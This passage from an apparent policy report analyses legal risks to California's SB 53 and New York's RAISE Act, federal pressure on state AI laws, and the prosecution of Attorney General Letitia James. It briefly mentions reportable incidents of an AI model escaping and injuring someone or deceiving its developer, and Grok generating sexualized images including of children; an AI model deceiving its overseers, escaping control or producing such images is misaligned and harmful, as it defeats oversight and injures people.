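A trial judge's decision doesn't bind other judges, and a higher court could reverse it. But the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, has been fairly receptive to laws that require factual disclosures. In *National Electrical Manufacturers Association v. Sorrell* (2001), it applied *Zauderer* to a Vermont law requiring labels on lamps that contain mercury, even though the law was mainly meant to protect the environment rather than prevent deception. New York's RAISE Act therefore looks somewhat safer from a free speech challenge than California's SB 53, although the two laws impose nearly the same duties.

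That advantage could disappear if the Second Circuit agreed with Cronan. Two appeals courts would then disagree about nearly identical rules, which would make the US Supreme Court more likely to take up the question, and its ruling would bind both states.

### Which duties are most exposed

No court has applied these tests to SB 53 or the RAISE Act. Of four central duties, publishing a framework looks the most exposed to a First Amendment challenge, followed by complying with it, reporting incidents and, finally, not making false statements.

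The *X Corp.* ruling suggests that a state can require developers to publish the parts of a framework that describe existing practices, such as security for model weights. The assessments of catastrophic risk are more open to legal challenge, because they are forecasts of events that have never happened and use the state's definition of a catastrophe. A developer would compare them to the climate-risk reports.

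California could reasonably answer that SB 53 lets a company choose its own risk thresholds and conclude that the danger is negligible, and that it doesn't require the company to say what society should do about AI. The law firm Akerman makes a similar point about a comparable Illinois law, likening it to federal securities rules because it lets the public judge what companies disclose. The risks in a frontier framework also come from the company's own product, while the climate reports covered the effects of outside events on the company.

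If a court applied strict scrutiny anyway, California would probably lose. In the climate case, the court thought the state could have encouraged voluntary reports instead, and several AI developers published safety frameworks voluntarily before SB 53. The law could also fail intermediate scrutiny. The court upheld the emissions reporting requirement partly because studies had found that reporting cut emissions by about 7% to 8%. SB 53 is too new for comparable evidence that publishing a framework makes a model safer.

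The duty to follow the framework mainly regulates conduct, so it would be hard to attack as compelled speech if it didn't depend on a document that the law makes the company write. If a court struck down only the duty to publish the framework, a company might still have to write one privately and follow it. If the court also struck down the duty to write it, the company would have no required framework to follow. This is a realistic danger because the *NetChoice* court blocked the duty to plan for risks along with the duty to assess them.

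An incident report that a model escaped and injured someone is a factual account of a company's own operations. Governments have long required similar reports about industrial accidents and stolen data. The requirement to report a model that deceives its developer is the most open to a free speech challenge, because the company must judge whether the deception materially increased catastrophic risk. Keeping the reports confidential protects companies' secrets but may complicate the state's defense, because a report that no customer or investor can read has a weak link to any commercial transaction. The court in *NetChoice* ruled against the required assessments even though they were confidential.

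The First Amendment doesn't protect false or misleading commercial speech, so a state may ban a developer from advertising safeguards it doesn't have. A chief executive's essay or testimony about the future of AI would be a harder case because it may not be commercial speech. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a law against lying about military medals, so the First Amendment protects some false statements. Both AI laws prohibit false statements but reduce the risk of punishing protected speech by excusing reasonable statements made in good faith.

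An attorney general who wanted to enforce SB 53 with the least constitutional risk would sue over a false statement about a measurable fact, such as whether a company had run a test it advertised. The accusation that OpenAI ignored its framework when it released GPT-5.3-Codex would have been a riskier first case, because OpenAI could have challenged both the duty to write a framework and the state's reading of the one it wrote.

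### Whether the risk discourages enforcement

A cautious attorney general might prefer not to sue under SB 53, because a court could strike the law down and companies could then stop publishing their frameworks.

The weakness in this argument is that companies often sue first.

| Law | When companies sued | When companies first had to comply |
|---|---|---|
| California, children's risk assessments | December 2022 | July 2024 |
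| California, content-moderation reports | September 2023 | January 2024 |
| California, climate disclosures | January 2024 | 2026 |
| New York, content-moderation reports | June 2025 | January 2026 |
| California, AI training data | December 2025 | January 2026 |

The companies sued before any of them could have missed a deadline, so none of the suits was a response to an enforcement case, and restraint by the attorney general would not have prevented them. xAI has also sued Colorado over that state's AI law, which shows that a frontier developer is willing to sue a state.

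SB 53 may be an exception, because no developer seems to have challenged it in court in its first eleven months. Companies have mostly chosen to comply, but the state can't rely on that to last, and an enforcement suit could end it. A suit by one company, X, brought down AB 587's reporting rules, though other large platforms were apparently planning to comply, according to a comment by Eric Goldman that AEI quotes.

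#### Reasons to sue first

An attorney general who sues first can choose the facts, such as a clear lie about a safety test, that make the law easiest to defend. If the state lost, a ruling limited to that conduct would also do less damage. A company that challenges the law before anyone has enforced it can concentrate on the most vulnerable provision and imagine the worst uses of it.

The AG can also choose the court. A state-law case that an AG files in state court usually stays there, as Florida's suit against OpenAI did, and federal judges are often reluctant to interrupt a state's ongoing enforcement case. California state judges must follow the US Supreme Court on the First Amendment, but not the Ninth Circuit. A company that sues first can choose federal court, where the rulings against California bind the trial judge. Other developers could still file their own federal suits, so filing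 in state court would give the AG only a limited advantage.

The pending xAI decision is a better reason for caution. Bonta could reasonably wait for it before deciding how to plead a case under SB 53, though the likely one-year limit on seeking the law's penalties leaves him little time to wait.

#### What the attorneys general have done

Neither Bonta nor James seems to have said publicly that free-speech risk discouraged them from bringing a case under a disclosure law. Their conduct in court offers some indirect evidence, most of which suggests that they don't avoid these disputes. Bonta defended AB 587 on appeal, and his office is now defending AB 2013. James defended New York's similar social media law after California had lost the AB 587 appeal.

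An attorney general's decision to defend a law is separate from the decision to enforce it. Offices normally defend state laws as part of their job, and critics would accuse an attorney general of overriding the legislature if the office refused. Enforcement is optional, so an office could defend a law against every challenge while avoiding enforcement actions that might provoke one.

The AB 587 settlement is the clearest sign that legal risk affected Bonta's choices. He could have gone to trial or asked the Supreme Court to hear the case, but settling avoided the chance of a national precedent and kept the less vulnerable parts of the law. However, he settled after an appeals court had ruled against the state, so the settlement shows how he responded to a likely defeat. It is much weaker evidence that he would avoid suing in the first place.

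The legal fees probably did not worry the attorney general. The $345,576 payment equals about 16% of the $2.2 million his office requested for its first year of work on SB 53. A legal dispute with a richer company could cost more, but losing the law would matter far more than the fees.

Constitutional caution is only one possible reason Bonta left SB 53 out of the caption of his suit against OpenAI. Suing under older laws could also help him defend SB 53 later. Morrison Foerster notes that in the climate case, the court rejected California's claim that it needed the disclosures to prevent misleading statements, because the state hadn't shown that companies routinely made such statements. If Bonta proves that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards, his office will have some evidence of misleading statements in frontier AI, though from only one company.

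The xAI appeal may make the attorney general's motives easier to judge. A ruling for California would reduce the legal risk without changing his staff, his party or the facts of the OpenAI case. If he then added SB 53 claims based on evidence he already had, constitutional caution would become a much more convincing explanation for the delay. If he still left them out, he probably had other reasons.

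## Federal lawsuits and funding conditions against state AI laws

An AI company that challenges a state law may have federal support. On 11 December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to sue states over their AI laws, restrict those states' funding and draft a federal law to override the state laws. The agencies have carried out little of the order. The Justice Department has supported xAI in lawsuits against Colorado and Minnesota, but there is no sign that it has sued over SB 53 or the RAISE Act.

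### What the order tells agencies to do

The White House's *Executive Order 14365* (2025) calls for a "minimally burdensome" national policy on AI. It gave the US Attorney General 30 days to create the AI Litigation Task Force solely to challenge state AI laws that conflict with that policy. The order suggests arguing that a state law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce or that existing federal regulations preempt (override) it, but the task force can also use any other legal ground.

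Trump's executive order gave the Commerce Department 90 days to publish a list of "onerous" state laws. The list must include laws that require AI models to alter truthful answers and laws that may force developers to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment. A critic could argue that SB 53 and the RAISE Act fall into the disclosure category. The order names only Colorado's AI law, but Baker Botts' *March 2026 federal deadlines that will reshape the AI regulatory landscape* lists both frontier laws among those it could affect. California has many laws at risk because it has enacted more AI regulations since 2016 than any other state, according to The Markup's *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order* (2025).

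States on the list would lose access to leftover money from a federal broadband program, "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law". For other grants, agencies must consider whether they can make a state sign a binding agreement not to enforce a listed or challenged AI law while it receives the money. The provision on other grants is the only part of the order aimed directly at enforcement, which the AG decides on in California and New York.

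The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) must consider a national disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) must explain when federal consumer law preempts state laws that make models alter truthful answers. The FCC's work matters more for the two frontier laws, because both require developers to report information and neither sets requirements for a model's answers.

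Finally, White House advisers must propose a federal law that would preempt conflicting state laws. The proposal can't preempt state laws on child safety, data center infrastructure or a state's own use of AI. But this exemption limits only the proposal, so the task force could still sue over a child-safety law. The White House has said it won't target state laws that protect children and consumers, according to *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News.

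### Why the order cannot cancel a state law

Taft's *Executive Order 14365* notes that the order does not overturn any state AI law. Under the US Constitution, state law must give way to the Constitution, federal statutes and treaties. An executive order is an instruction from the president to federal officials, and it can override state law only if Congress has given the president that power. Congress has not done so for AI safety. If it had, the president would not have needed to request legislation in the order. Techdirt's *Trump Pretends To Block State AI Laws; Media Pretends That’s Legal* (2025) criticized some headlines for reporting that Trump had blocked states from passing AI laws.

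SB 53 therefore stays in force until a court blocks it or Congress preempts it. The arguments the order suggests look weak against this law. A state law is not invalid just because it affects companies elsewhere. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the US Supreme Court let stand California's ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, although nearly all the affected farms were in other states. There also seems to be no federal regulation on catastrophic AI risk for SB 53 to contradict. A free-speech challenge would be stronger, but a developer could bring it more easily than the federal government, since the speech rights belong to the developer.

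### What agencies had done by December 2026

| Part of the order | Deadline | Known result |
|---|---|---|
| AI Litigation Task Force | 10 January 2026 | Created on 9 January |
| List of onerous state laws | 11 March 2026 | Missed; no list known |
| Notice on leftover broadband money | 11 March 2026 | Missed; no AI condition known |
| Conditions on other grants | None | No known use against an AI law |
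| FCC proceeding on disclosure | 90 days after the list appears | Waiting for the list |
| FTC policy statement | 11 March 2026 | Still missing in late June |
| Proposal for a federal law | None | Published in March 2026 |

Only the Justice Department met its deadline, as Andy Jung of the think tank TechFreedom wrote in a June commentary for the Washington Legal Foundation (WLF, 2026). The missing list has held up other parts of the order. The FCC's deadline depends on the list, which is also supposed to determine which states lose money under the broadband notice.

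New York's RAISE Act has attracted more hostility than California's SB 53. On 19 February, two House Republicans, Gabe Evans of Colorado and Nick Langworthy of New York, asked the Commerce Department to consider both the RAISE Act and Colorado's law, according to S&P Global Market Intelligence. *Patchwork or Consensus* (Hayden, 2026) reports that the administration has also cited those two laws as "woke". The label suits the RAISE Act poorly, because the act concerns catastrophic risk and imposes nearly the same duties as SB 53.

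In November the Justice Department created another AI task force. *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse* (Dille, 2026) reports that the group will organize the department's criminal and civil AI cases and handle its contacts with a White House body called the Super Intelligence Force. This work is different from suing states, so the group's creation is not a sign that more such suits are coming.

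### How much broadband money is at stake

Congress created the $42 billion Broadband Equity, Access and Deployment program in 2021 to bring internet service to places without it. The Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) runs the program. The executive order targets the money left over after states planned their construction projects, about $21 billion according to Roll Call's *NTIA opens door to new federal broadband grants* (2026).

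The figures for the two states come from NTIA's *BEAD Final Proposal* (2026) for California and NTIA's *BEAD Final Proposal New York Overview* (2025).

| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Total allocation | $1,864 million | $665 million |
| Planned construction | $1,415 million | $287 million |
| Left over | $449 million | $377 million |
| Share left over | 24% | 57% |

Neither state is known to have lost any of this money because of an AI law. In June NTIA's head, Arielle Roth, told a House subcommittee that there was "no final decision" on linking the funding to state AI laws, according to Roll Call's *Billions in rural broadband funds still on hold* (2026). Doris Matsui, a California Democrat, objected that Congress "did not condition broadband funding on whether a state regulates AI". If NTIA imposed such a condition, a state could make the same argument in court, because an agency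 needs authority from Congress to add conditions to a grant.

In early September NTIA opened some of the leftover money to new construction and put off deciding on other uses. *More Non-Deployment Guidance Not Coming Soon, NTIA Says* (Neenan, 2026) reports that the agency did not expect to decide right away. At the end of the month six senators, including Republicans Susan Collins and Bill Cassidy, were still pressing for an answer, according to *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds* (Keith, 2026). Republican states are waiting for this money too, so a long dispute over AI laws would hurt the administration.

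California's construction money also came late. In June, California and Illinois were the only states without approved plans. Nanette Barragán, a California Democrat, suggested that politics was the reason, which Roth denied. California received formal notice of its grant on 31 August, and nobody has shown that its AI laws caused the delay.

The risk of losing the leftover federal money gives Bonta little reason to hold back a case under SB 53. California would lose its eligibility for having the law, whether or not he enforced it, so the threat is aimed at the legislators who could repeal it. The amount is also small compared with the $175 billion in federal money that California says its lawsuits have protected.

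Requiring a state to promise not to enforce a law would put more pressure on its AG, and the broadband program already does this. Condition 50 of the program's grant terms bars states from enforcing their broadband laws against internet providers that receive the money. *Trump Administration Could Nullify California Internet Protections* (Dayen, 2026) reports that the condition would last 14 years in California and cover future laws. California accepted the $1.4 billion grant in November but said it still wanted to enforce its net neutrality law and a telephone-service rule, according to *California Accepts BEAD Funding, But Disputes Trump White House Conditions* (Neenan, 2026).

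Condition 50 does not concern AI safety, but a similar grant condition could cover SB 53. Governor Newsom, not Bonta, had to decide whether California would take the grant. If a future governor promised not to enforce SB 53 in return for a grant, the AG might still be free to sue under the law, but the state could lose the grant as a result.

### The Colorado case

The order targeted only one law by name, Colorado's 2024 AI law, SB 24-205. The law requires companies to guard against "algorithmic discrimination" in AI systems that help decide who gets a job, a mortgage or a place at a school. It also requires disclosures and reports, and the state's AG enforces it. Legislators had set it to take effect on 30 June 2026.

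xAI sued Colorado's Democratic AG, Phil Weiser, in federal court on 9 April 2026. On 24 April the Justice Department (2026) moved to intervene, which means joining the case as a party. It argued that the law violates the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection because it makes companies prevent unintended differences between racial groups or between the sexes, while excusing some discrimination meant to increase diversity. Harmeet Dhillon, who heads the department's Civil Rights Division, said it would "not stand on the sidelines".

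Weiser agreed the same day to pause enforcement, and the court blocked enforcement three days later, according to WLF. Legislators then advanced a narrower bill to replace the law, and Jung expected Governor Jared Polis to sign it.

Jung calls this the task force's first win. But the court acted after Weiser had agreed to the pause, so its order is weak evidence of how a judge would have ruled on the constitutional arguments.

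Colorado's leaders had wanted to change the law for two years, so the dates alone don't show that Weiser gave in to federal pressure. Polis, a Democrat, published his reservations when he signed the law in May 2024. The next month he and Weiser joined the bill's main Senate sponsor in promising to revise it. In August 2025 the legislature postponed the law from February to June 2026. All of this happened before Trump signed the order.

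Weiser also gave up very little. The law had not taken effect, so no company could have broken it yet, and his office would otherwise have had to prepare to enforce rules that the legislature was likely to replace. Lawyers rarely negotiate a pause in an afternoon, so he and xAI had probably been discussing one before the Justice Department joined the case. He may have known that the department would join, though, and its support for xAI could have made a long case less attractive. Emails between the two sides from before 24 April would show how much the department's involvement influenced his decision.

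Local and federal opposition also overlapped. Rep. Gabe Evans, who represents a Colorado district, listed his own state's law first in the letter to the Commerce Department, according to his office. Opponents who had failed to repeal the law in Colorado could ask the federal government for help.

Federal pressure may have sped up a retreat that Colorado had already begun. Colorado's case is therefore weak evidence that the same pressure would stop an AG from enforcing a law that the state's leaders still support.

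### The Minnesota case

Minnesota is a better test because its leaders did support the law that xAI challenged. The law, which passed almost unanimously in May 2026, bans AI tools that make fake nude images of real people. xAI sued on 29 July, three days before the law took effect, and a judge denied the company's request to block it.

In August the Justice Department filed a statement of interest, a brief that lets the federal government give its opinion without joining the case. Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026) reports that the brief cited the executive order. The department argued that Minnesota's definition of an intimate image was broader than the federal one and could cover a fake picture of a shirtless man in a swimming pool. It also warned that excessive state laws could harm national security.

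The next day, Minnesota's AG, Keith Ellison, a Democrat, asked the court to dismiss xAI's suit. His motion relied on the record of Grok, the company's chatbot, which by one estimate had generated about 3 million sexualized images in 11 days, including roughly 23,000 of children. Ellison's job required him to defend the law, so the motion shows only that the federal brief did not make him abandon that defense. He has yet to show whether he will enforce the law against other companies.

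The filing also shows that the order's exemption for child safety offers little protection to state laws that cover adults as well as children. Minnesota's law covers both, and the department attacked its breadth.

### Why SB 53 has not drawn a federal suit

The Justice Department has gone to court against Colorado's AI law, though it joined xAI's case instead of starting its own. xAI also sued first in Minnesota. The Associated Press overlooked the Colorado case when it reported in June that the White House had given no sign of going to court against a state's AI law.

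This pattern may explain why SB 53 has not yet faced a federal suit. No developer seems to have challenged it, and Jung notes that the department faces greater obstacles when it sues alone. The department's equal-protection argument from Colorado would also not work against SB 53, because the law does not regulate discrimination. The RAISE Act has not taken effect, so the department may still sue over it.

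If Bonta or James sued a developer under one of these laws, the company would have a reason to challenge the law in its defense, and the Justice Department could then file a brief supporting the company. An enforcement case could therefore lead to a federal challenge, which neither state has faced. But both federal filings so far helped the same company, so they are weak evidence that the department would do the same for OpenAI or Anthropic.

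### Bills in Congress

Congress could preempt state AI laws, which the order can't do. In 2025 Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, tried to add a moratorium on state AI laws to a budget bill, but the Senate rejected the moratorium 99 to 1. The White House renewed the effort in March 2026 with a framework that asked Congress to preempt state AI laws that "impose undue burdens".

WLF says three later proposals would preempt state law in different ways. One, a draft by Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, would override state laws that conflict with it. Another, a bipartisan Senate bill, would give the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation a permanent role in developing voluntary practices. Jung argues that the bill could preempt state laws by implication, though a court might doubt that voluntary practices leave no room for state rules.

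The third would affect SB 53 and the RAISE Act most directly. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released it in the House on 4 June. It would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks. In return, states could not make or enforce laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*.

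The draft would leave general laws in place, along with state laws on how people use AI products. California could therefore probably continue its suit against OpenAI under older laws, but Bonta could not add a claim for SB 53's penalties. California probably allows only one year to seek those penalties, so the deadline for claims over violations just before the ban could pass while the ban was still in effect.

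The draft quickly ran into opposition. A House commission on AI said the draft could not serve as the basis for "productive dialogue", and Anthropic wanted any preemption to be narrow. *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that an AI safety group told Roll Call the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. *White House offers to trade state AI preemption for federal online safety* (Stan, 2026) reports that the White House offered that same month to support online safety laws for children, among other measures, if Congress would preempt state AI laws. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, so a preemption bill will need much more support from them.

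AGs have jointly lobbied against preemption. In November 2025, 36 AGs from both parties asked Congress not to block state AI laws. On 24 September 2026, a bipartisan group of 26 asked for a federal law that would regulate AI development without preempting the states (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans*, 2026). The 26 also wanted full authority to enforce the federal rules, which would let AGs in states without a frontier AI law sue over catastrophic risk.

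The second letter asked Congress to regulate AI, which a Republican AG could oppose while still wanting to protect state laws. Its smaller number of signatures therefore does not show that AGs had become more afraid of the federal government.

### Whether federal pressure discourages attorneys general

A chilling effect occurs when someone decides not to act because they fear the consequences, rather than because of the merits. Here, an attorney general with good evidence and enough staff would drop a case, delay it or leave out claims under the AI law because of what federal officials might do.

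SB 53 took effect three weeks after Trump signed the order, so Bonta has never been able to enforce the law without the federal threat. Researchers therefore cannot test the order's effect by comparing his enforcement before and after it.

The Colorado agreement is consistent with a chilling effect, although local opposition explains most of it. Bonta's suit against OpenAI is also consistent with one, because he left SB 53 out of the caption, as an AG who feared a federal challenge to the state's AI law might do. The order targets AI laws, while the White House has promised to spare laws that protect consumers. Suing under older law would let Bonta pursue the company without giving the Justice Department an obvious reason to get involved.

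Most of Bonta's other conduct counts against this explanation, including his dozens of suits against the Trump administration. His office is also defending California's training-data law against xAI in the Ninth Circuit, as Law360 reported in July, even though that law is a likely candidate for the Commerce Department's list. An AG who wanted to avoid a federal dispute over AI would have had more reason to settle that case. The wish for a court order and the gaps in SB 53 also explain the caption, with no need to assume that Bonta feared the federal government.

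The bipartisan letters are weaker evidence, because an AG could sign both and still avoid a risky lawsuit.

Federal pressure could even encourage enforcement, as the theory of partisan conflict predicts, because Bonta and James won re-election in states where opposing Trump is popular. Criminal charges against an attorney general might have a different effect, because they threaten the official and not just the law.

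The clearest sign of a chilling effect would be an SB 53 case that Bonta's staff recommended and Bonta rejected because of the order. No such case is known, and the office's internal memos would normally stay confidential.

### Pressure on legislatures and governors

Federal pressure may work better on legislators, who can repeal a law, and governors, who can accept a grant's conditions, than on an AG, who can only decline to enforce the law. Colorado's legislature, for example, had the power to repeal the law that the federal government was targeting.

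New York also weakened its law. Governor Hochul signed the first RAISE Act eight days after Trump signed the order, having already agreed to cut its penalties. But the cuts brought the law closer to California's, which predates the order, so Hochul's wish to match California is a simpler explanation than a sudden response to Trump.

Elsewhere the order seems to have had little effect on legislatures. States introduced more AI bills in 2026 than in 2025, according to the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit that the Associated Press quoted in June. Illinois legislators voted almost unanimously for a frontier safety bill that went beyond California's by requiring independent audits. Its sponsor, Mary Edly-Allen, dismissed Trump's threat, saying "we're pretty independent".

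Legislators had become more cautious before the order, after governors vetoed or blocked several broad AI bills. Many of the newer bills cover narrower subjects, such as chatbots that talk to children. So far, the states that have backed away from AI laws amid federal pressure are mainly those whose leaders already had doubts, and California's leaders have expressed few doubts publicly about SB 53. A federal grant that required the state not to enforce SB 53 would test their commitment more. From January, the decision whether to accept such a grant would belong to Governor Becerra, a former attorney general who sued the first Trump administration more than 100 times.

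## Federal criminal cases against state attorneys general

A federal criminal case threatens a state attorney general personally, with prison, legal bills and the loss of a career, whereas federal lawsuits and grant conditions threaten the state's law or budget. Letitia James is the only state AG whom the Trump administration is known to have charged with a crime. From 1 January 2027, she will be the only official who can seek the RAISE Act's main penalties.

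### The charges against James

James promised to investigate Donald Trump when she first ran for attorney general, and later sued him and his company for inflating the value of their properties. She won a judgment of more than $450 million in 2024. A state appeals court threw out the money award in August 2025 but upheld the finding of fraud. At a 2024 campaign rally, Trump said that James and the judge in that case should "be arrested and punished accordingly", according to Michigan Public's *Justice Department indicts Letitia James after pressure from Trump* (2025).

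In 2025, Bill Pulte, whom Trump had put in charge of the federal agency that oversees housing finance, accused James of mortgage fraud. Before prosecutors charged her, Ed Martin, a Justice Department official, wrote to her lawyer that he would take her resignation "as an act of good faith", according to *Every Time the Trump Justice Department Went After His Critics* (Henderson, 2026). The letter links the inquiry to her job more directly than the charges do.

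Erik Siebert, the interim US attorney for eastern Virginia, was the first prosecutor responsible for the case. He reportedly doubted that charges against James, or against the former FBI director James Comey, would hold up. He resigned on 19 September 2025, hours after Trump told reporters he wanted him out. The next day Trump posted a message to Pam Bondi, then the US Attorney General, in which he called James, Comey and Senator Adam Schiff "guilty as hell" and demanded justice "NOW!!!" Within 48 hours Bondi had replaced Siebert with Lindsey Halligan, a former White House aide who had never worked as a prosecutor. Halligan presented the case alone to a grand jury, which indicted James on 9 October.

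According to the indictment in *United States of America v. Letitia A. James* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia, 2025), James bought a house in Norfolk, Virginia, in August 2020 for about $137,000. She borrowed $109,600 on terms that required her to use it as a second home. Prosecutors alleged that she instead rented it to a family of three and reported it as rental property on her tax forms. They put her gain at $18,933 over the life of the loan, which is about $50 a month if the loan runs for 30 years. Nearly all of that gain came from paying 3% interest instead of the 3.815% an investor would have paid.

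The two charges were bank fraud and making false statements to a lender. Each carries up to 30 years in prison, though a first offender who gained so little would almost certainly get far less.

Halligan said "no one is above the law" and called the alleged conduct a tremendous breach of the public's trust (U.S. Attorney's Office, Eastern District of Virginia, *New York State Attorney General Indicted*). James called the charges "baseless" and said Trump's only goal was "political retribution at any cost" (Axios, *New York AG Letitia James indicted for alleged bank fraud*, 2025). She pleaded not guilty on 24 October.

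### Why the judge dismissed the case

James argued that the prosecution was vindictive, meaning that the government had charged her to punish her for exercising her legal rights. In the federal courts that cover Virginia, a defendant making this claim normally has to prove that the prosecutor acted out of genuine hostility and would not otherwise have brought the case, and few succeed. Trump's post and Siebert's removal gave James unusually good evidence, but she would still have had to connect Trump's hostility to the prosecutor's decision. The government could also answer that a grand jury had found enough evidence to charge her.

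The case ended before any judge had decided the vindictiveness claim, as Goudsward (2026) reported for Reuters in *US appeals court to hear DOJ bid to revive cases*. Judge Cameron Currie dismissed the charges on 24 November 2025 because Halligan had no authority to bring them. Federal law lets the US Attorney General fill a vacant US attorney's post for 120 days, after which the district's judges choose the interim prosecutor. The 120 days began with Siebert's appointment in January 2025, before Bondi took office, and ran out that May, so Bondi had no power to appoint Halligan in September.

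Bondi had also tried to approve Halligan's work retroactively. Currie rejected this in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia's *Opinion and Order Granting Motion to Dismiss Indictment* (2025), reasoning that it would let the government "send any private citizen off the street" to obtain an indictment. James asked for a permanent dismissal to deter similar cases against the president's opponents. Currie refused, which left prosecutors free to charge James again.

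Federal prosecutors sought an indictment twice, but grand juries in Norfolk and Alexandria declined, according to Henderson. A grand jury normally hears only the prosecution's evidence and has to find only probable cause. Two refusals therefore suggest that the case was weak or that the jurors distrusted it, though no trial has tested the evidence.

The Justice Department also appealed. At a hearing on 15 September 2026, its lawyer said that an "error in the title" should not have ended the case (Naham, 2026, *Appeals court mentions Judge Cannon as Trump DOJ tries to revive Comey*). Two of the three judges seemed to agree with Currie that the improper appointment doomed the case (Law360, *4th Circ. Appears Split On Reviving Comey, James Indictments*). The court does not seem to have ruled by early December.

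Even if the government lost that appeal, a properly appointed prosecutor could still charge James over the 2020 loan application. Federal law allows ten years to bring these charges, so the deadline would be the summer of 2030, a few months before her new term ends.

### Federal inquiries into official work

The mortgage charges concern a private purchase, although James was already AG when she bought the house. Federal prosecutors have also sought records about the official work of two AGs' offices, which is closer to what an AG might face over an AI case.

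In 2025 John Sarcone, then the top federal prosecutor in northern New York, subpoenaed James's office about its lawsuits against Trump and the National Rifle Association, according to Hausmann's *Acting U.S. attorney was serving illegally when he subpoenaed Letitia James* (2026). On 21 August 2026 a federal appeals court said that Sarcone, like Halligan, had been serving unlawfully, according to CBS News' *Appeals court says federal prosecutor who subpoenaed Letitia James was unlawfully appointed*.

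The other office belongs to Minnesota's AG, Keith Ellison. On 20 January 2026 the Justice Department served subpoenas on six state and local offices, including his, for records about immigration enforcement, according to the *Immigration Enforcement Subpoenas Order* (2026). The department said it was investigating whether officials had obstructed federal agents.

Judge Patrick Schiltz blocked the subpoenas in a ruling made public on 22 June. He found that their "dominant purpose" was to force Minnesota officials to help enforce immigration law and to "harass and retaliate against them" for refusing, according to the Associated Press' *Federal judge halts Trump administration effort to subpoena Walz* (2026). The department replied that it took obstruction "extremely seriously" and would continue to investigate within the law.

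| Federal action | Subject | Official conduct? | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subpoenas to James's office, 2025 | Its cases against Trump and the National Rifle Association | Yes | Blocked because of the prosecutor's unlawful appointment |
| Charges against James, October 2025 | The mortgage on a house in Virginia | No | Dismissed; two grand juries refused new charges; appeal apparently undecided |
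| Subpoena to Ellison's office, January 2026 | State policy on immigration enforcement | Yes | Blocked because of its purpose |

There may be other inquiries, since grand juries work in secret.

A president who wants to prosecute another AG can avoid the appointment problem by using a Senate-confirmed prosecutor. Schiltz's objection is harder to avoid because it concerns the government's motive, but he is a trial judge, so judges elsewhere don't have to follow him.

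### How a prosecution could deter without a conviction

A criminal case can discourage an attorney general long before a verdict. An attorney general charged over private conduct needs a private defense lawyer, and has to pay unless the state or donors do. The case also takes time. New York Attorney General Letitia James was under indictment for only 46 days, but the government was still trying to revive the charges the following September. An accusation of fraud is especially awkward for an official who sues companies for fraud, because those companies can use it to question the official's motives.

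Other AGs may take the case as a warning. Trump named James publicly before the indictment, so they have little doubt about why she attracted attention. But they can also see that such cases have done poorly in court. Protect Democracy, a legal group that tracks them, counts 40 federal actions against Trump's critics since January 2025 and says most have failed, according to Henderson. The total depends on which actions the group treats as retaliation.

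An AG who feared federal prosecution could let another state lead a lawsuit, or sue a less well-connected company, without giving up litigation altogether. James has some protection when she sues the administration, because she usually files with other states. Newsday's *Letitia A. James for New York State attorney general* (2026) reports that the Democratic AGs of 22 states meet by video at least once a week to coordinate. A president would struggle to retaliate against all of them. James would lack that protection under the RAISE Act, because she would have to sue alone.

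The risk of prosecution would also depend on which company the attorney general sued. Trump has more reason to care about a suit against a political ally than one against a company he has no ties to. The Justice Department has already supported Elon Musk's xAI in lawsuits against two states. If fear of prosecution influenced James, she would likely be less willing to sue xAI than OpenAI over the same violation. The theory of partisan conflict instead predicts that a Democratic AG would prefer a target close to the administration.

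### How charges could help an attorney general

In a state where Trump is unpopular, an AG can campaign on having stood up to him. James's opponent, Saritha Komatireddy, had Trump's endorsement and accused James of using the office against her political opponents. Newsday's editorial board had also criticized James for making her fights personal, but it called the indictment retaliation and endorsed her as "a skilled fighter".

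James won by a margin 11 points larger than in 2022, but the margin for Bonta, who faced no charges, grew by 13 points. A good year for Democrats therefore explains her result at least as well as sympathy over the charges does. The election is better evidence that the charges did her little harm than that they won her votes.

The effect on donations is unknown. James's campaign filings could show whether contributions jumped after October 2025, although donors also give more as an election approaches. Comparing her filings with those of other Democratic AGs who were running that year would help separate the two causes.

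### What James did after the indictment

A year after the indictment, James was still a major participant in the Democratic AGs' suits against the administration. It is much harder to establish whether she sued more or less often than before.

Even the total number of suits is uncertain. Newsday's editorial board wrote in late October 2026 that New York had taken part in 65 of more than 100 cases. Three days later, *Making their case* (Clukey, 2026) reported in the same newspaper that James had brought more than 80. The lower figure may leave out suits that New York filed separately. These totals average between three and four suits a month over the 21 months since Trump's inauguration, but neither separates suits filed before the indictment from those filed after it.

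James's office announces its lawsuits in dated press releases, so a researcher could compare how often she sued the administration before and after her October 2025 indictment. A simple count might mislead, because a new administration issues many orders in its first months, and James's pace might have slowed anyway once there were fewer to challenge. Her share of the Democratic AGs' joint cases would be a better measure. If she had joined most of them before the indictment and far fewer afterward, while Bonta's share stayed the same, the charges would be a plausible reason.

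There is less evidence about whether the indictment affected James's cases against companies. Four weeks after it, she and two other AGs announced their student-data settlement with Illuminate Education. Her office was still working, but the case dated from a 2022 breach, and the staff would probably have finished it even if she had become more cautious. During the campaign she promised more cases over price gouging and wage theft, so at least in public she was not retreating from suits against businesses. She has no known lawsuit against OpenAI, but neither do most other AGs, and federal prosecutors had not charged them.

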